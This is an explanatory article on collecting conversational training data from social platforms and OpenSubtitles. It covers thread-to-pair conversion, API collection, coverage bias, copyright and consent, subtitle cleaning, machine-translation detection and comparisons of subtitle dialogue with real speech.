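# Collecting conversational training data from social networks and film subtitles

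## What a conversational corpus is and how an interface supplies one

A conversational corpus is a collection of text in which people address and answer one another, gathered and processed for research or for training a model. Its basic unit is the turn, one speaker's uninterrupted contribution to a conversation. Developers of language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from examples, want such collections because encyclopedia articles and news reports contain few casual exchanges. Much of the text comes from film and television subtitles and from posts on social platforms.

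Developers can use a conversational corpus at two stages of training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text from a broad corpus. In fine-tuning, the model trains further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

### Why developers look beyond the ordinary web

C4, a 750-gigabyte collection of filtered web pages that many developers have used for pretraining, contains almost no text from the large social platforms. In *SMILE*, Bashlovkina, Matthews and colleagues (2023) found that 0.005% of it came from Reddit and none from Twitter, Facebook or Telegram. They attribute the lack of tweets to C4's filters, which removed offensive language, paragraphs that were too short and sentences without closing punctuation. Many casual posts fail at least one of those tests.

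That figure describes four platforms in one corpus, and written discussion is more common elsewhere on the web. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by format. Comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3% of it, and transcripts of speech, a category that includes interviews and court hearings, made up 2.5%. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) counted tokens (words or pieces of words) in another English web collection and found 314 billion in interactive discussion, 695 billion in informational description and 32 billion in spoken material. Speech is much scarcer than written discussion, and most of the speech that does appear is formal.

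How much discussion remains in training data depends on how developers filter it. Wettig and colleagues compared two common quality filters. FineWeb-Edu, which scores pages for educational value, cut the share of comment sections from 8.3% to 4.4%. The DCLM project's filter, which selects text resembling a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, raised the share to 12.4%. Developers who judge their data by standard benchmarks have a reason to prefer the lower share. When Myntti and colleagues trained small models on one kind of text at a time, the model trained on interactive discussion scored well below those trained on instructions or opinion pieces. But the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, and none of them scored a reply in a conversation.

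Commissioning conversations is an alternative, but it is slow. Switchboard, a corpus of transcribed telephone calls, holds about 3 million words. For *Talking to myself* (2018), Fainberg, Krause and colleagues paid pairs of online workers 70 cents each to chat about films or sport. Of the 618 dialogues they collected, about a third were incomplete, and in another third one worker dropped out and the remaining worker made up the rest. They got better results by paying one person to write both sides, and collected 3.6 million words this way.

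*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena, a Google chatbot trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. Human judges marked whether each of its replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The average of the two rates was 72% for the basic version of Meena and 86% for people.

### From a thread to training examples

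On most platforms, a conversation forms a tree. The first message is the root, and each reply is attached to the message it answers. Suppose Ana posts "is the 14 running today?" and Ben replies "nope, road's flooded". Ana answers Ben with "ugh, walking then". Carla replies to Ana's first message with "mine came 10 min ago".

To train a model to reply, developers cut the tree into context-response pairs. Each pair consists of one or more earlier turns and the turn that answers them. The context is the path from the root down to the message just above the response, so the four messages give three pairs:

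| Context | Response |
|---|---|
| is the 14 running today? | nope, road's flooded |
| is the 14 running today? / nope, road's flooded | ugh, walking then |
| is the 14 running today? | mine came 10 min ago |

Ana's first message doesn't reply to anything, so it is never used as a response. The first and third pairs have the same context but contradictory responses, which is normal in this kind of data. The model learns a range of plausible replies but can't check which one is correct about the bus. Carla's message is on another branch, so the second pair leaves it out, even if Ana had read it before she wrote.

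Meena's developers used this method with up to seven earlier turns as context. Their filters removed, among other things, any message with a web link in it, along with every reply beneath it. If Ben had linked to a traffic notice, his message and Ana's answer would both have been removed, leaving one pair out of three. Henderson, Budzianowski and colleagues (2019), in *A Repository of Conversational Datasets*, also filtered by length, dropping any pair in which either side had fewer than 9 characters or more than 128. That rule would have excluded a reply of just "ugh" from Ana. One-word replies were common in the conversations that Fainberg and colleagues paid for, so a rule like this removes a normal part of conversation.

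Subtitles don't mark which line replies to which. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) treated each subtitle sentence as the reply to the one before it, and accepted that the same character might have spoken both.

The same thread can also go into pretraining as plain text, with no division into context and response. The model then learns to predict every word of it. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, compared three ways of doing this with Reddit threads:

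- Each message becomes a document of its own. Ana's "ugh, walking then" stands alone, with nothing to show what she was answering.
- Chains of comments become short dialogues, up to a fixed depth, and the opening post stays separate.
- The whole thread becomes one document, with indentation to mark the level of each reply. Ben and Carla would each sit one step in, and Ana's answer to Ben two steps.

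Training on separate messages gave the best results in models of about a billion parameters. The team suspected that the threaded formats brought in too many short and repeated comments. Their tests, like those of Myntti and colleagues, were mainly question answering and commonsense reasoning, so the results do not show which format best teaches a model to hold a conversation. Meta's team for the language model OPT kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread, which would drop Carla's reply in the bus example and, by the team's account, shrank the data by 66%.

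### Requesting posts through an interface

An application programming interface (API) is a documented way for a program to request data from a service. Details differ between platforms, but data collection usually follows these steps.

1. The developer registers, accepts a contract and receives a key, a long string of characters that identifies the developer in every request.
2. The program sends the key with a query, such as all public posts in Portuguese from the past week that contain a given word.
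3. The service returns one page of results, perhaps 100 posts. Each post arrives as a record with its text, an identifier, the author's account, the time and, if it is a reply, the identifier of the post it answers.
4. The page ends with a marker for the next one. The program sends the query again with that marker, and repeats this until no marker comes back.
5. The service counts the requests made with each key. Once the program reaches the rate limit, say 300 requests in 15 minutes, further requests return an error until the period is over.

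The reply links make the result a conversation. If Ana's first post has identifier 101 and an empty reply field, Ben's and Carla's records both point to 101, and Ana's second message points to Ben's. *Beyond Digital "Echo Chambers"* (2022) describes rebuilding Twitter conversations by attaching each reply to its parent until every tree is complete. A keyword query often returns a reply without its parent. The program must then request the parent by its identifier, and if the author has deleted that post, the thread stays incomplete.

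Hori and Hori ran a competition to build customer-service chatbots from Twitter exchanges, described in *End-to-end Conversation Modeling Track in DSTC6* (2017). Twitter did not let third parties distribute its data, so the organisers gave entrants a collection program instead of a dataset. Entrants had to run it repeatedly, for example once a day, because Twitter limited the volume of each download and older tweets could no longer be downloaded.

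A scraping program collects text without the interface by loading the pages a visitor would see and extracting the text from them. This is broadly how Bashlovkina and colleagues built their own platform corpus. The program needs no key, but there is no documentation describing the data it will get. A redesign of the site can break the program, and replies may be linked only by their position on the screen.

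A bulk database dump contains posts that somebody else has already collected. Henderson and colleagues read 3.7 billion Reddit comments from a public database and turned them into training examples in about an hour and 40 minutes. Downloading the same comments would take about three and a half years at the invented rate limit above of 100 posts a page and 300 pages every 15 minutes. The drawback is that a dump is a copy from a certain date, so it still contains posts that their authors delete later.

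A platform supplies a licensed feed under a private agreement, delivering posts to a paying customer in bulk or as a continuous stream. The two sides negotiate the price, the permitted uses and any duty to remove deleted posts. Outsiders can rarely check what the feed contains.

### Whose language a corpus holds

Corpus builders often call a collection representative without saying of whom. Survey research has terms for specifying this, and *TED-On* (2019) applies them to data from online platforms. The target population is the set of people or conversations that a corpus is meant to represent, such as everyone who speaks Italian. The sampling frame is the set of items that the collection method could reach, such as public posts that an interface returns for Italian. Coverage error comes from the mismatch between the two and exists before anyone draws a sample.

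The sampling frame includes automated accounts, which are not part of the population, so Meena's developers dropped authors with "bot" in their usernames. It also leaves out private messages and nearly all talk at home, which are part of the population. Some conversations are also lost over time. *Testimole-Conversational* (2026), which presents 30 billion words from Italian forums and newsgroups, warns that many boards have probably vanished permanently, along with their posts.

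A short formula gives the size of the resulting error. Let c be the share of speakers whom the frame covers, m_in the mean rate of some feature among them, and m_out the mean rate among everyone else. The true mean for the population is c × m_in + (1 − c) × m_out. A corpus drawn from the frame gives m_in. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

bias = (1 − c)(m_in − m_out)

Suppose a platform reaches a fifth of a language's speakers, so c = 0.2. Those speakers use slang abbreviations 30 times per thousand words, and everyone else uses them 10 times. A corpus collected from the platform gives a rate of 30, but the true rate is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14, so the bias is 16. Collecting ten times as many posts from the same platform would leave the bias at 16, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of posts.

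Low coverage does no harm if the two groups behave alike, since the second bracket is then zero. Pew Research Center (2015) compared answers to 406 survey questions with and without the people who did not take surveys online, and only nine results changed by 5 percentage points or more. This is reassuring for opinion polls in which most of the panel was already online, but less so for informal language, where the platform itself may encourage the abbreviations that a researcher wants to count. The harder problem is that researchers cannot measure m_out from the corpus and need another source, such as recorded speech.

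The formula also assumes that every covered speaker contributes equally, but a few people may write most of the text on a platform. *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (2026), on the uneven undercount in Uruguay's 2023 census, gives a second version that allows for degrees of inclusion. It uses the covariance between a person's chance of being counted and the quantity of interest. For a corpus, the amount of text each speaker contributes replaces that chance, and the bias is the covariance divided by the average contribution. In the example, covered speakers contribute 1 unit and the rest 0, so the covariance is 3.2, the average is 0.2 and the bias is again 16. If the heaviest posters also use the most slang, the bias grows even though c stays the same.

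### Contract, licence and consent

Someone who can access a post may still lack permission to train a model on it. Three permissions are involved, and people often confuse them.

The platform's terms of service are a contract that binds those who accept it. They may allow a developer to read posts but not pass them on, as Twitter's did in the chatbot competition, or they may forbid model training outright. Someone who gets the same posts from a third party's dump may never have agreed to the terms, though other laws can still apply.

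A copyright licence comes from whoever owns the words. On social platforms, the owner is usually the post's author, who grants the platform a licence on signing up. The wording of that licence determines whether the platform can extend it to a model developer. Film dialogue is more likely to belong to a studio. Some countries' laws permit certain copying without a licence, and courts and legislators are still working out how far this applies to AI training. Adiwardana and colleagues describe Meena's source as "public domain social media conversations", which can be confusing because public domain works in copyright law are those that nobody owns, and a post does not become one just because anyone can read it.

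Consent has to come from the speaker, but a developer can satisfy both the platform and the copyright owner without asking her. Ana may have accepted the platform's terms years before anyone thought of training a chatbot on her messages. *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) discusses one way of asking, in which users hand over their own records. But if Ana donates her thread about the bus, Ben's and Carla's replies go with it, even if they haven't consented.

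## OpenSubtitles: turning film subtitles into a corpus

OpenSubtitles is a website where volunteers share subtitle files for films and television episodes. Researchers turned these files into a corpus of the same name for use in machine translation, since a popular film may have subtitles in more than 20 languages. Chatbot developers later adopted the corpus for its informal dialogue.

Fans write some of the subtitles from scratch, copy others from DVDs or streams, and translate others from existing files, according to Lison and Doğruöz's *Detecting Machine-translated Subtitles in Large Parallel Corpora*. A fan who wants Spanish subtitles for a Japanese film but doesn't know Japanese may translate the English ones. The researchers had no direct record of who made each file. A line in the corpus may therefore be dialogue as the actors spoke it, a subtitler's shorter version, or a translation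 of either.

### From an upload to a list of sentences

In *OpenSubtitles2016*, Lison and Tiedemann describe how they processed millions of subtitle files. A volunteer might, for example, copy the English subtitles from a DVD of a crime drama and upload them. The file consists of numbered blocks, each with a start time, an end time and one or two lines of text. One block might read "I called the station twice" and the next "and nobody picked up. Where were you?"

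The administrators of OpenSubtitles supplied 3.36 million subtitle files in a database dump rather than through an interface. Each file came with a language code, an upload date, a download count, any user ratings and the film's identifier in IMDb, an online film database.

The program first had to work out each file's character encoding, because the same byte can stand for different letters in different encodings. Byte 233 is "é" in the encoding that Windows used for Western Europe and "й" in its Cyrillic encoding. OpenSubtitles accepts any encoding, so Lison and Tiedemann listed the plausible ones for each language. Where several were possible, a detection program chose the most likely one from the file's contents. They call this step difficult and error-prone, especially for older files.

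The program next joins the blocks into sentences. Subtitlers divide text to fit the screen, with at most two lines of 40 to 50 characters, shown for one to six seconds. The program goes through the blocks in order and scores how likely each one is to continue the previous sentence, using clues such as the time gap and the punctuation. In the example, the first block has no full stop and the second follows a fraction of a second later, so the program joins them. It then splits the text at the full stop and the question mark, which gives two sentences, "I called the station twice and nobody picked up" and "Where were you?"

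### Correcting misread characters

DVDs store subtitles as pictures, so a volunteer needs character-recognition software to turn them into text. The software often confuses "i", capital "I" and "l". Lison and Tiedemann corrected such errors with a noisy-channel model, which treats the text in the file as a distorted copy of the text on the screen. For each word, the program calculates

P(w_t | o_t, w_{t−1}) = α × P(o_t | w_t) × P(w_t | w_{t−1})

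Here o_t is the word in the file at position t, w_t is a candidate for the word on the screen, and w_{t−1} is the word before it. The first factor after α is the error model, the chance that the software would turn w_t into o_t. The second is the language model, the chance that w_t follows w_{t−1}, which the researchers took from Google's counts of word sequences on the web. The constant α makes the probabilities of all the candidates add up to 1.

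Suppose the software has read "called" as "caIled", with a capital "I" as the third letter. The program considers two candidates, "called" and the string as it stands. With invented figures, let the software make this mistake 1% of the time and copy the word correctly 99% of the time. Let "called" follow "I" with probability 0.002 and "caIled" follow it with probability 0.0000001, since web pages contain a few such errors too. The products are:

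- for "called", 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.00002
- for "caIled", 0.99 × 0.0000001 = 0.000000099

Dividing each product by their sum gives "called" a probability of 99.5%, so the program makes the correction.

The same arithmetic can leave an error in place. For example, the software may turn "you will fail" into "you will fall". Both words are common after "will", and unless "fail" is about a hundred times as common there as "fall", the error model outweighs the language model and "fall" stays.

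Lison and Tiedemann tested a conservative setting, which corrects a word only when an error is highly likely, and an aggressive one, which corrects a word whenever an error is more likely than not. Precision is the share of corrections that were right, and recall is the share of errors that the program corrected.

| Language | Setting | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Conservative | 99.2% | 78.3% |
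| English | Aggressive | 99.1% | 83.5% |
| Romanian | Conservative | 95.0% | 26.2% |
| Romanian | Aggressive | 94.8% | 29.4% |

Even the aggressive setting left about seven in ten Romanian errors uncorrected, partly because the program changes only one character per word. It can't repair "caIIed", for example, where the software has misread both l's. Romanian also had the smallest language model of the 11 languages tested, and the program skipped many names because they were too rare to appear in the model.

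These rates come from files that the team chose because they probably contained recognition errors and because a cleaner subtitle existed for the same film. They don't give the error rate of the whole corpus. The correction covered only 11 European languages, so recognition errors in the other 49 languages remained.

### Language checks and metadata

Uploaders choose the language label themselves and sometimes get it wrong. Lison and Tiedemann dropped languages with fewer than ten files, most of which were mislabelled. For the remaining files, they used a language identification tool to estimate the probability that the text matched its label. They stored this probability with each file, along with the number of corrections and the film's genre, release year and original language.

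A film's original language matters to anyone who wants natural dialogue. The Turkish subtitles for an American film are a translation of what the actors said. A developer can use the metadata to keep only Turkish subtitles for Turkish films, but this makes the corpus much smaller.

The 2016 edition has 2.8 million files and 17.2 billion tokens, from about 153,000 films and episodes. The amount of text in each language depends on who uses the site and has little to do with the number of speakers. Dutch has 98,200 files, Persian 6,500 and Hindi 57. English has about three files for every film or episode, so the corpus repeats many lines with small differences.

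### Matching translations by time

To build translation data, the program finds sentences with the same meaning in two languages. It first scores the possible pairs of files for each film, using features such as upload date, user rating and the language check, and tries the ten best pairs. It then goes through the two files in each pair together and matches the sentences that overlap most in time. If "Where were you?" is on screen from 64.9 to 66.0 seconds and a Finnish sentence from 65.0 to 66.2 seconds, they overlap for one second and probably form a pair.

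Copies of a film can run at different speeds. An hour of film shot at 24 frames a second finishes 144 seconds early when played at 25, so matching subtitles by time alone would pair every line near the end with the wrong one. The program therefore looks for anchor points, such as similar words in both subtitle files, and uses them to adjust the starting time and speed.

This gave 1,689 language pairs, the largest being English and Spanish with 49 million sentence pairs. Many are loose translations, because subtitlers shorten the dialogue differently in each language. In *OpenSubtitles2018*, Lison, Tiedemann and Kouylekov give the example of "Oh, I bet it does" paired with a French line meaning "The contrary would have surprised me". For the 2018 edition, they scored every sentence pair so that users could discard the worst. The scores are rough, since the model behind them explained only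 47% of the variation in the quality measure it was predicting.

### What the files lack for dialogue

Translation needs only matching sentences, but a chatbot developer also needs to know who is speaking, which subtitle files rarely show. Some subtitlers put a dash before each line when two people speak in the same block, but the dash doesn't identify either of them. The files also don't mark where one conversation ends and another begins, as *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) points out.

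Suppose the crime drama continues with "My phone died", after which the film cuts to a courier at a different door. Vinyals and Le's method in *A Neural Conversational Model*, which takes every sentence as a reply to the one before, makes three training pairs from the four sentences:

| Context | Response | What happens in the film |
|---|---|---|
| I called the station twice and nobody picked up. | Where were you? | The same person goes on speaking |
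| Where were you? | My phone died. | Another person replies |
| My phone died. | Sign here, please. | A new scene begins |

Only the second pair is a real exchange. The first trains the model to continue the user's speech instead of answering it, and the third joins two unrelated lines. No one knows what share of pairs in the full dataset has these faults, because finding out would require the missing labels.

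Vinyals and Le trained their model on 62 million sentences. They measured it by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The model scored 17, compared with 28 for a simpler statistical model. But they built the validation data the same way as the training data, so predicting a speaker's next sentence improved the score as much as predicting a reply.

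The model also contradicted itself in Vinyals and Le's sample conversations. It said it was a lawyer when asked for its job, and a doctor when asked what it did. They blamed the simplicity of the model and the dataset. Without speaker labels, a model can't learn from the training data which answers belong to the same person.

Other researchers copied the method. Hori and Hori used it to make 31 million two-sentence dialogues for an optional task in their 2017 chatbot competition, but no team entered that task.

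### Recovering the turns

In 2016, Lison and Raveesh Meena tried to restore the turn boundaries automatically. They matched subtitles with transcripts that named the speakers, and used the result to train a classifier that predicts whether two consecutive sentences belong to the same turn. The classifier doesn't need the film itself, because it uses the wording, timing and layout of the text, along with subtitles for the same film in other languages.

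The classifier was right for 78% of the sentence pairs in a test set, but always giving the more common answer would have been right for at least half of them. If its errors were independent, it would judge all five pairs correctly in only 29% of six-sentence passages (0.78^5 ≈ 0.29). Human annotators also found the task difficult, which suggests that the text alone often isn't enough to decide. Even when the classifier gets a boundary right, it doesn't identify who is speaking.

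Film scripts do name the speakers, so developers can identify who is talking by matching subtitles to scripts where they exist. Lison and Bibauw (2017), in *Not All Dialogues are Created Equal*, did this for 1,069 films and 6,398 television episodes. They kept pairs in which the speaker changed and only two people were talking, and removed any turn with a character's name or a word outside the model's vocabulary. This left 95,624 pairs, about 0.1% of the English examples.

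That was too few to train a good chatbot, so they used the pairs to judge the rest of the corpus. They trained a second network to tell the selected pairs from random ones, and it gave every pair in the corpus a weight between 0 and 1. The chatbot then learned by minimising a weighted total of its errors:

total error = Σ w_i × L_i

L_i is the chatbot's error on pair i, and w_i is the weight of that pair. A pair with weight 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with weight 0.1, so pairs that are probably replies influence the model more than pairs that are probably continuations.

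Lison and Bibauw tested the method on models that choose a response from a list. Given ten candidate responses to film dialogue, the unweighted model ranked the real one first 44% of the time and the weighted model 47%. For stage plays, the rates were 52% and 56%. In one of their examples, the context ended with a general asking whether the listener recognised his voice. The unweighted model chose a line in which another general introduces himself, while the weighted model chose a reply beginning "Yes, sir."

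Human judges did not confirm the improvement. They rated how well responses fitted the context on a five-point scale. The average was 2.97 without weighting and 3.04 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The judges also often disagreed with each other. Lison and Bibauw suspect that film dialogue is hard to judge without seeing the scene. If so, the missing context also makes the dialogue hard for a model to learn from, even with better turn boundaries.

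### Machine-translated subtitles

Some uploaders run an existing subtitle file through an online translator and post the result unedited. Lison and Doğruöz found an English file for a 1945 Danish film, apparently translated from a French version. A French line meaning "How will you go about it?" became "How are you take you?" A man named Michael became "it", because French uses the same pronoun for "he" and "it" and the software translated one sentence at a time.

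The site asks uploaders to flag machine translations, but few want to admit that their file is poor. Only 4,999 files had the flag. English had the most, with 669, followed by Indonesian with 580 and Spanish with 519.

To find the others, Lison and Doğruöz trained classifiers on the flagged files and 50,000 files that they presumed to be human work because users had rated them highly. The classifiers used several kinds of evidence:

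- Machine translations contain more unknown words, because the translator copies what it can't translate. One French file still contained the English "tryin'".
- An uploader has no reason to change the timing. The researchers divided the number of timestamps that two files share by the number of different timestamps in both. If each file has 1,000 and they share 950, the score is 950 ÷ 1,050, or 0.90.
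- Machine translations follow the source closely in sentence length and grammar, whereas human subtitlers shorten and rephrase.

Timing alone is poor evidence, because official subtitles from the same DVD often share their timestamps. Of the files the researchers selected for scoring at least 0.99, only 36% had the flag.

The best classifier, a small neural network, had a precision of 62% and a recall of 66%, for an F1 score of 0.64. Lison and Doğruöz then ran it on 30,000 random files and adjusted its outputs so that they could be read as probabilities. From this sample, they estimated that 327,000 of the corpus's 3.7 million files, or about 9%, were machine-translated.

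They give this estimate a standard deviation of only 336 files, which makes it look far more precise than it is. That figure covers only the random variation that would remain if the probability for each file were correct. Sampling 30,000 files could add a standard deviation of up to about 6,000.

Errors in the labels are a bigger problem. Some flagged files were well written and probably flagged by mistake. Some files presumed to be human translations mixed machine-translated and edited sentences, and others had so many character-recognition errors that the classifier mislabeled them as machine translations. The researchers therefore say the 9% also includes other files of similarly low quality.

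The mix of files in the training data is another reason for caution. Flagged files made up 9% of the data because Lison and Doğruöz chose 50,000 files for comparison. If they used the same data to adjust the probabilities, that choice would have biased the estimate towards 9%, whatever the true share was.

The classifier can still help clean the corpus. At a setting that wrongly removes 1% of human files, it catches 51% of the flagged ones. If the estimate of 327,000 is right, this would remove about 167,000 machine translations and 34,000 human files from the full corpus. But machine translation has improved since the researchers trained the classifier, and fluent errors are harder to catch. OpenSubtitles says it has offered AI subtitle generation since 2023, so the 9% figure may not hold for newer uploads.

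### The 2024 edition and how to get it

The number of files in the corpus has more than doubled since 2018. *OpenSubtitles2024* (Tiedemann and Luo, 2026) presents the newest edition.

| Edition | Files | Tokens | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.8 million | 17.2 billion | 60 |
| 2018 | 3.7 million | 22.2 billion | 60 |
| 2024 | 7.7 million | 40 billion | 92, including variants |

The 2018 edition also added flags for machine translations and for subtitles made for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers. Those subtitles describe sounds as well as speech, so a developer who wants only dialogue has to remove notes such as "(Mystical music)".

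Researchers can download the 2024 edition from OPUS, a public collection of translated texts, through its website, API or software tools. The download page, OPUS's *OpenSubtitles*, lists 94 languages rather than 92. OPUS asks users to link to the subtitle site in anything they publish. According to the page, the token counts include duplicate sentences and documents, so the corpus has fewer than 40 billion tokens of distinct dialogue.

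Tiedemann and Luo kept the subtitles from 2024 out of the training data so that developers could test translation systems on them. According to *OpenSubtitles devtest*, the project's guide to these files, the archives have passwords to keep web crawlers from adding them to other training sets. The password is the file name, which stops automated collection but still lets people open the archives. The same test data is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, as *OpenSubtitles2024 Bilingual Benchmark*, which requires users to log in and share their contact details.

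OpenSubtitles also has its own API, intended mainly for media players. According to a help page from mid-2025, the site allowed 5 downloads a day without an account and 20 with a free one, and sold higher limits through a VIP subscription. Programs that still use the older API need a VIP account. In *Question about API*, a thread on the site's forum, someone replying for the site told a developer to use one key for the whole application, because the rate limit applies to each IP address.

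Downloading the 7.7 million files in the 2024 edition through the API, at 20 files a day, would take more than a thousand years. The API is enough for finding subtitles for a single film, but a corpus of this size depends on the administrators agreeing to share their database.

### Rights in film dialogue

That agreement doesn't settle the copyright in the dialogue, which usually belongs to studios because screenwriters sign over their rights when they are hired. A translator may have separate rights in a translation, and the volunteer who uploads a file may have none.

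The English subtitles became widely used in language models through the Pile, an 825-gigabyte training dataset from the research group EleutherAI. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2020) included about 13 gigabytes of subtitles, 1.6% of the total, because they wanted natural dialogue and thought it might help models with creative tasks such as screenwriting. Meta also trained its OPT models on the Pile's subtitles.

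Few people in the film industry seem to have noticed the dataset until November 2024, when Alex Reisner published *There's No Longer Any Doubt That Hollywood Writing Is Powering AI* in The Atlantic. He found dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes in it, and reported that companies including Apple, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia had used it. His total is close to the 140,000 titles with English subtitles that Lison and colleagues counted in the 2018 edition.

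Writers objected that companies had taken their work without permission or payment to build systems that might replace them. Vince Gilligan, the creator of *Breaking Bad*, had already told the US Copyright Office that generative AI was a form of plagiarism. In December 2024 the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, urged the studios to sue; writers who have signed over a script can rarely do so themselves.

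Jörg Tiedemann, who has worked on every edition of the corpus, told Reisner that he was happy to see it used for language models, although he hadn't built it for that. His approval doesn't resolve the writers' complaint, because the dialogue was not his to license.

European courts have treated fan subtitles as infringing in some cases. In 2017 the Amsterdam District Court ruled against the Free Subtitles Foundation, a group of Dutch fans who had asked it to declare their work legal, and held that making and distributing subtitles requires the copyright holder's permission. The same year, a Swedish court convicted the founder of Undertexter, a fan subtitle site. Both cases bear on whether a developer has obtained the text lawfully, though neither was about AI training.

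In the United States, the main defence for training on copyrighted text is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Two federal judges in California accepted this defence in June 2025, in cases authors brought against Anthropic and Meta. The judge in the Anthropic case accepted it for training but did not excuse keeping a library of pirated books. The Rio Times (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reports that Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over those books received final approval in July 2026. In September 2026 an appeals court rejected fair use for a legal search tool trained on a competitor's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI.

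None of these cases concerned subtitles, and there are arguments on both sides. A chatbot doesn't replace a film the way a rival search tool replaces the original. But a model that writes scripts might compete with screenwriters, and the judge in the Meta case thought that this kind of market harm could often defeat a fair-use defence. A court could also hold the source of the files against a developer if it regarded fan uploads as pirated copies.

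European Union law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Article 3 of the 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works for scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone copy them for any purpose, including commercial training, unless the rights holder has reserved that right. Both require lawful access to the work, which is uncertain for a fan subtitle that infringes copyright. Both cover only copying, so neither lets a university publish the resulting corpus.

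German courts have begun to rule on how far the exceptions reach. In 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court allowed LAION, a nonprofit, to copy a photograph while building a free dataset for AI training, and a higher court upheld the result in December 2025. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics. It held that a model which has memorised lyrics and can reproduce them contains a copy, and that the mining exceptions don't cover that copy. By the same reasoning, a developer might be allowed to analyse film dialogue but be liable if the model can reproduce it.

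OPUS states that it owns none of the text and offers only files it believes it is free to redistribute. A copyright holder can send a notice identifying the work and the infringing material, and OPUS promises to remove that material from the next release if the request is legitimate. But the holder first has to find the material among 7.7 million files. Removal also doesn't affect copies that others have already downloaded, including the subtitles in the Pile, or models already trained on them.

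## The TV and Movies Corpora: how close subtitles come to real conversation

Developers who train chatbots on subtitles assume that characters in films talk much like real people. Mark Davies, a linguist at Brigham Young University, tested part of that assumption with two collections he built from OpenSubtitles files. The TV Corpus has 325 million words from 75,000 episodes, going back to the 1950s. The Movies Corpus has 200 million words from 25,000 films, going back to the 1930s. Both cover six English-speaking countries, and researchers can search them on English-Corpora.org.

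*The TV and Movies corpora* (Davies, 2021) gives cost as the main reason for using subtitles. Recording and transcribing conversation is so expensive that many spoken corpora have only one or two million words. The British National Corpus (BNC), a large collection of British writing and speech, has about 5 million words of everyday conversation from the late 1980s and early 1990s, and a 2014 update added 11.5 million. The two subtitle corpora together are more than 30 times as large as the original BNC conversations and the update combined.

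Davies first removed duplicates, because OpenSubtitles often has many files for the same film. *The Lord of the Rings: The Fellowship of the Ring* had 137, and keeping them all would have counted its dialogue 137 times. He kept the file with the best user rating for each title, which cut the film text from 768 million words to 188 million. Software then labelled every word with its part of speech, so researchers could search for grammatical patterns as well as words.

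### Phrases and grammar

Davies compared the BNC recordings only with British television from the 1980s and 1990s, about 7.3 million words, so that the country and period matched. He counted phrases typical of informal speech. The table gives some of the results per million words.

| Phrase | BNC, spoken part | British TV subtitles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "my God" | 57.4 | 135.8 | 2.4 |
| "right?" as a tag, as in "You're pretty tired, right?" | 27.5 | 82.5 | 3.0 |
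| A very short sentence such as "It's sad." | 12.7 | 76.8 | 6.1 |
| "don't leave" | 3.9 | 10.4 | 2.7 |
| "Get out" at the start of a sentence | 2.3 | 21.2 | 9.2 |

On these counts, television looks more informal than real speech, partly because only half of the BNC's spoken part is everyday conversation. The rest includes lessons, sermons and court hearings, where phrases like "Get out!" are rare. Plots also matter, since characters in a drama tell each other to leave more often than people in most families do.

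Matching the country and period also makes a large difference. *COCA*, a page on Davies's website, gives a similar comparison for the whole TV Corpus, most of which is American and more recent than the BNC recordings. In the whole corpus, "right?" is 12.4 times as frequent as in the BNC, compared with 3.0 times in the matched sample. Much of the larger gap probably comes from American usage or changes in English since the recordings.

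For grammar, Davies separated the BNC's everyday conversations from its more formal speech and compared three patterns:

- The progressive, as in "I was talking to someone", is most common in informal language. Its frequency in subtitles falls between those for conversation and formal speech.
- The passive, as in "the country was colonized", is most common in academic writing. Subtitles again fall between the two kinds of speech, with films closer to conversation than television is.
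- Pairs of nouns such as "car park" are common in newspapers, which need to save space. Subtitles are closer to conversation than to formal speech in how often they use them.

Subtitles are a little more formal than everyday conversation in their use of the progressive and the passive. Davies's release note, *The TV and Movie corpora* (2019), had described them as more informal than recorded speech in many cases, but it compared them with the whole spoken part of the BNC, which includes sermons.

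### What characters say more and less often

Davies chose which phrases to count, and a different list might have produced different results. Levshina (2017), in *Online film subtitles as a corpus*, avoided this problem by counting every n-gram, or sequence of n words, in her samples. "Kill" is a 1-gram and "I love you" is a 3-gram. She took 57 English subtitle files from OpenSubtitles, 23 of them for films originally in English, and compared them with British and American conversations, broadcasts, fiction and newspapers.

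She measured similarity by correlation, which is 1 when the frequencies in two samples rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. For single words, the original English subtitles correlated at 0.947 with British conversation, 0.821 with American fiction and 0.635 with British newspapers. These figures are high partly because a few very common words, such as "the" and "you", dominate the calculation. Three-word sequences are a harder test, and the correlations fell to 0.696 for conversation, 0.446 for fiction and 0.099 for newspapers.

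Levshina then looked for the words and phrases that differed most between subtitles and conversation. She used the odds ratio:

odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d)

Here a is the number of times a phrase occurs in the subtitles, b is the number of all other phrases of the same length there, and c and d are the equivalent counts for conversation. A result above 1 means the phrase is more typical of subtitles. She added 0.5 to each count to avoid dividing by zero, and excluded words concentrated in a few films, such as "Malkovich".

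| Word or phrase | Count in subtitles | Count in conversations | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| let's go | 241 | 12 | 13.6 |
| kill | 266 | 21 | 9.4 |
| I love you | 99 | 13 | 5.2 |
| I mean I | 2 | 64 | 0.027 |
| and I said | 2 | 121 | 0.014 |

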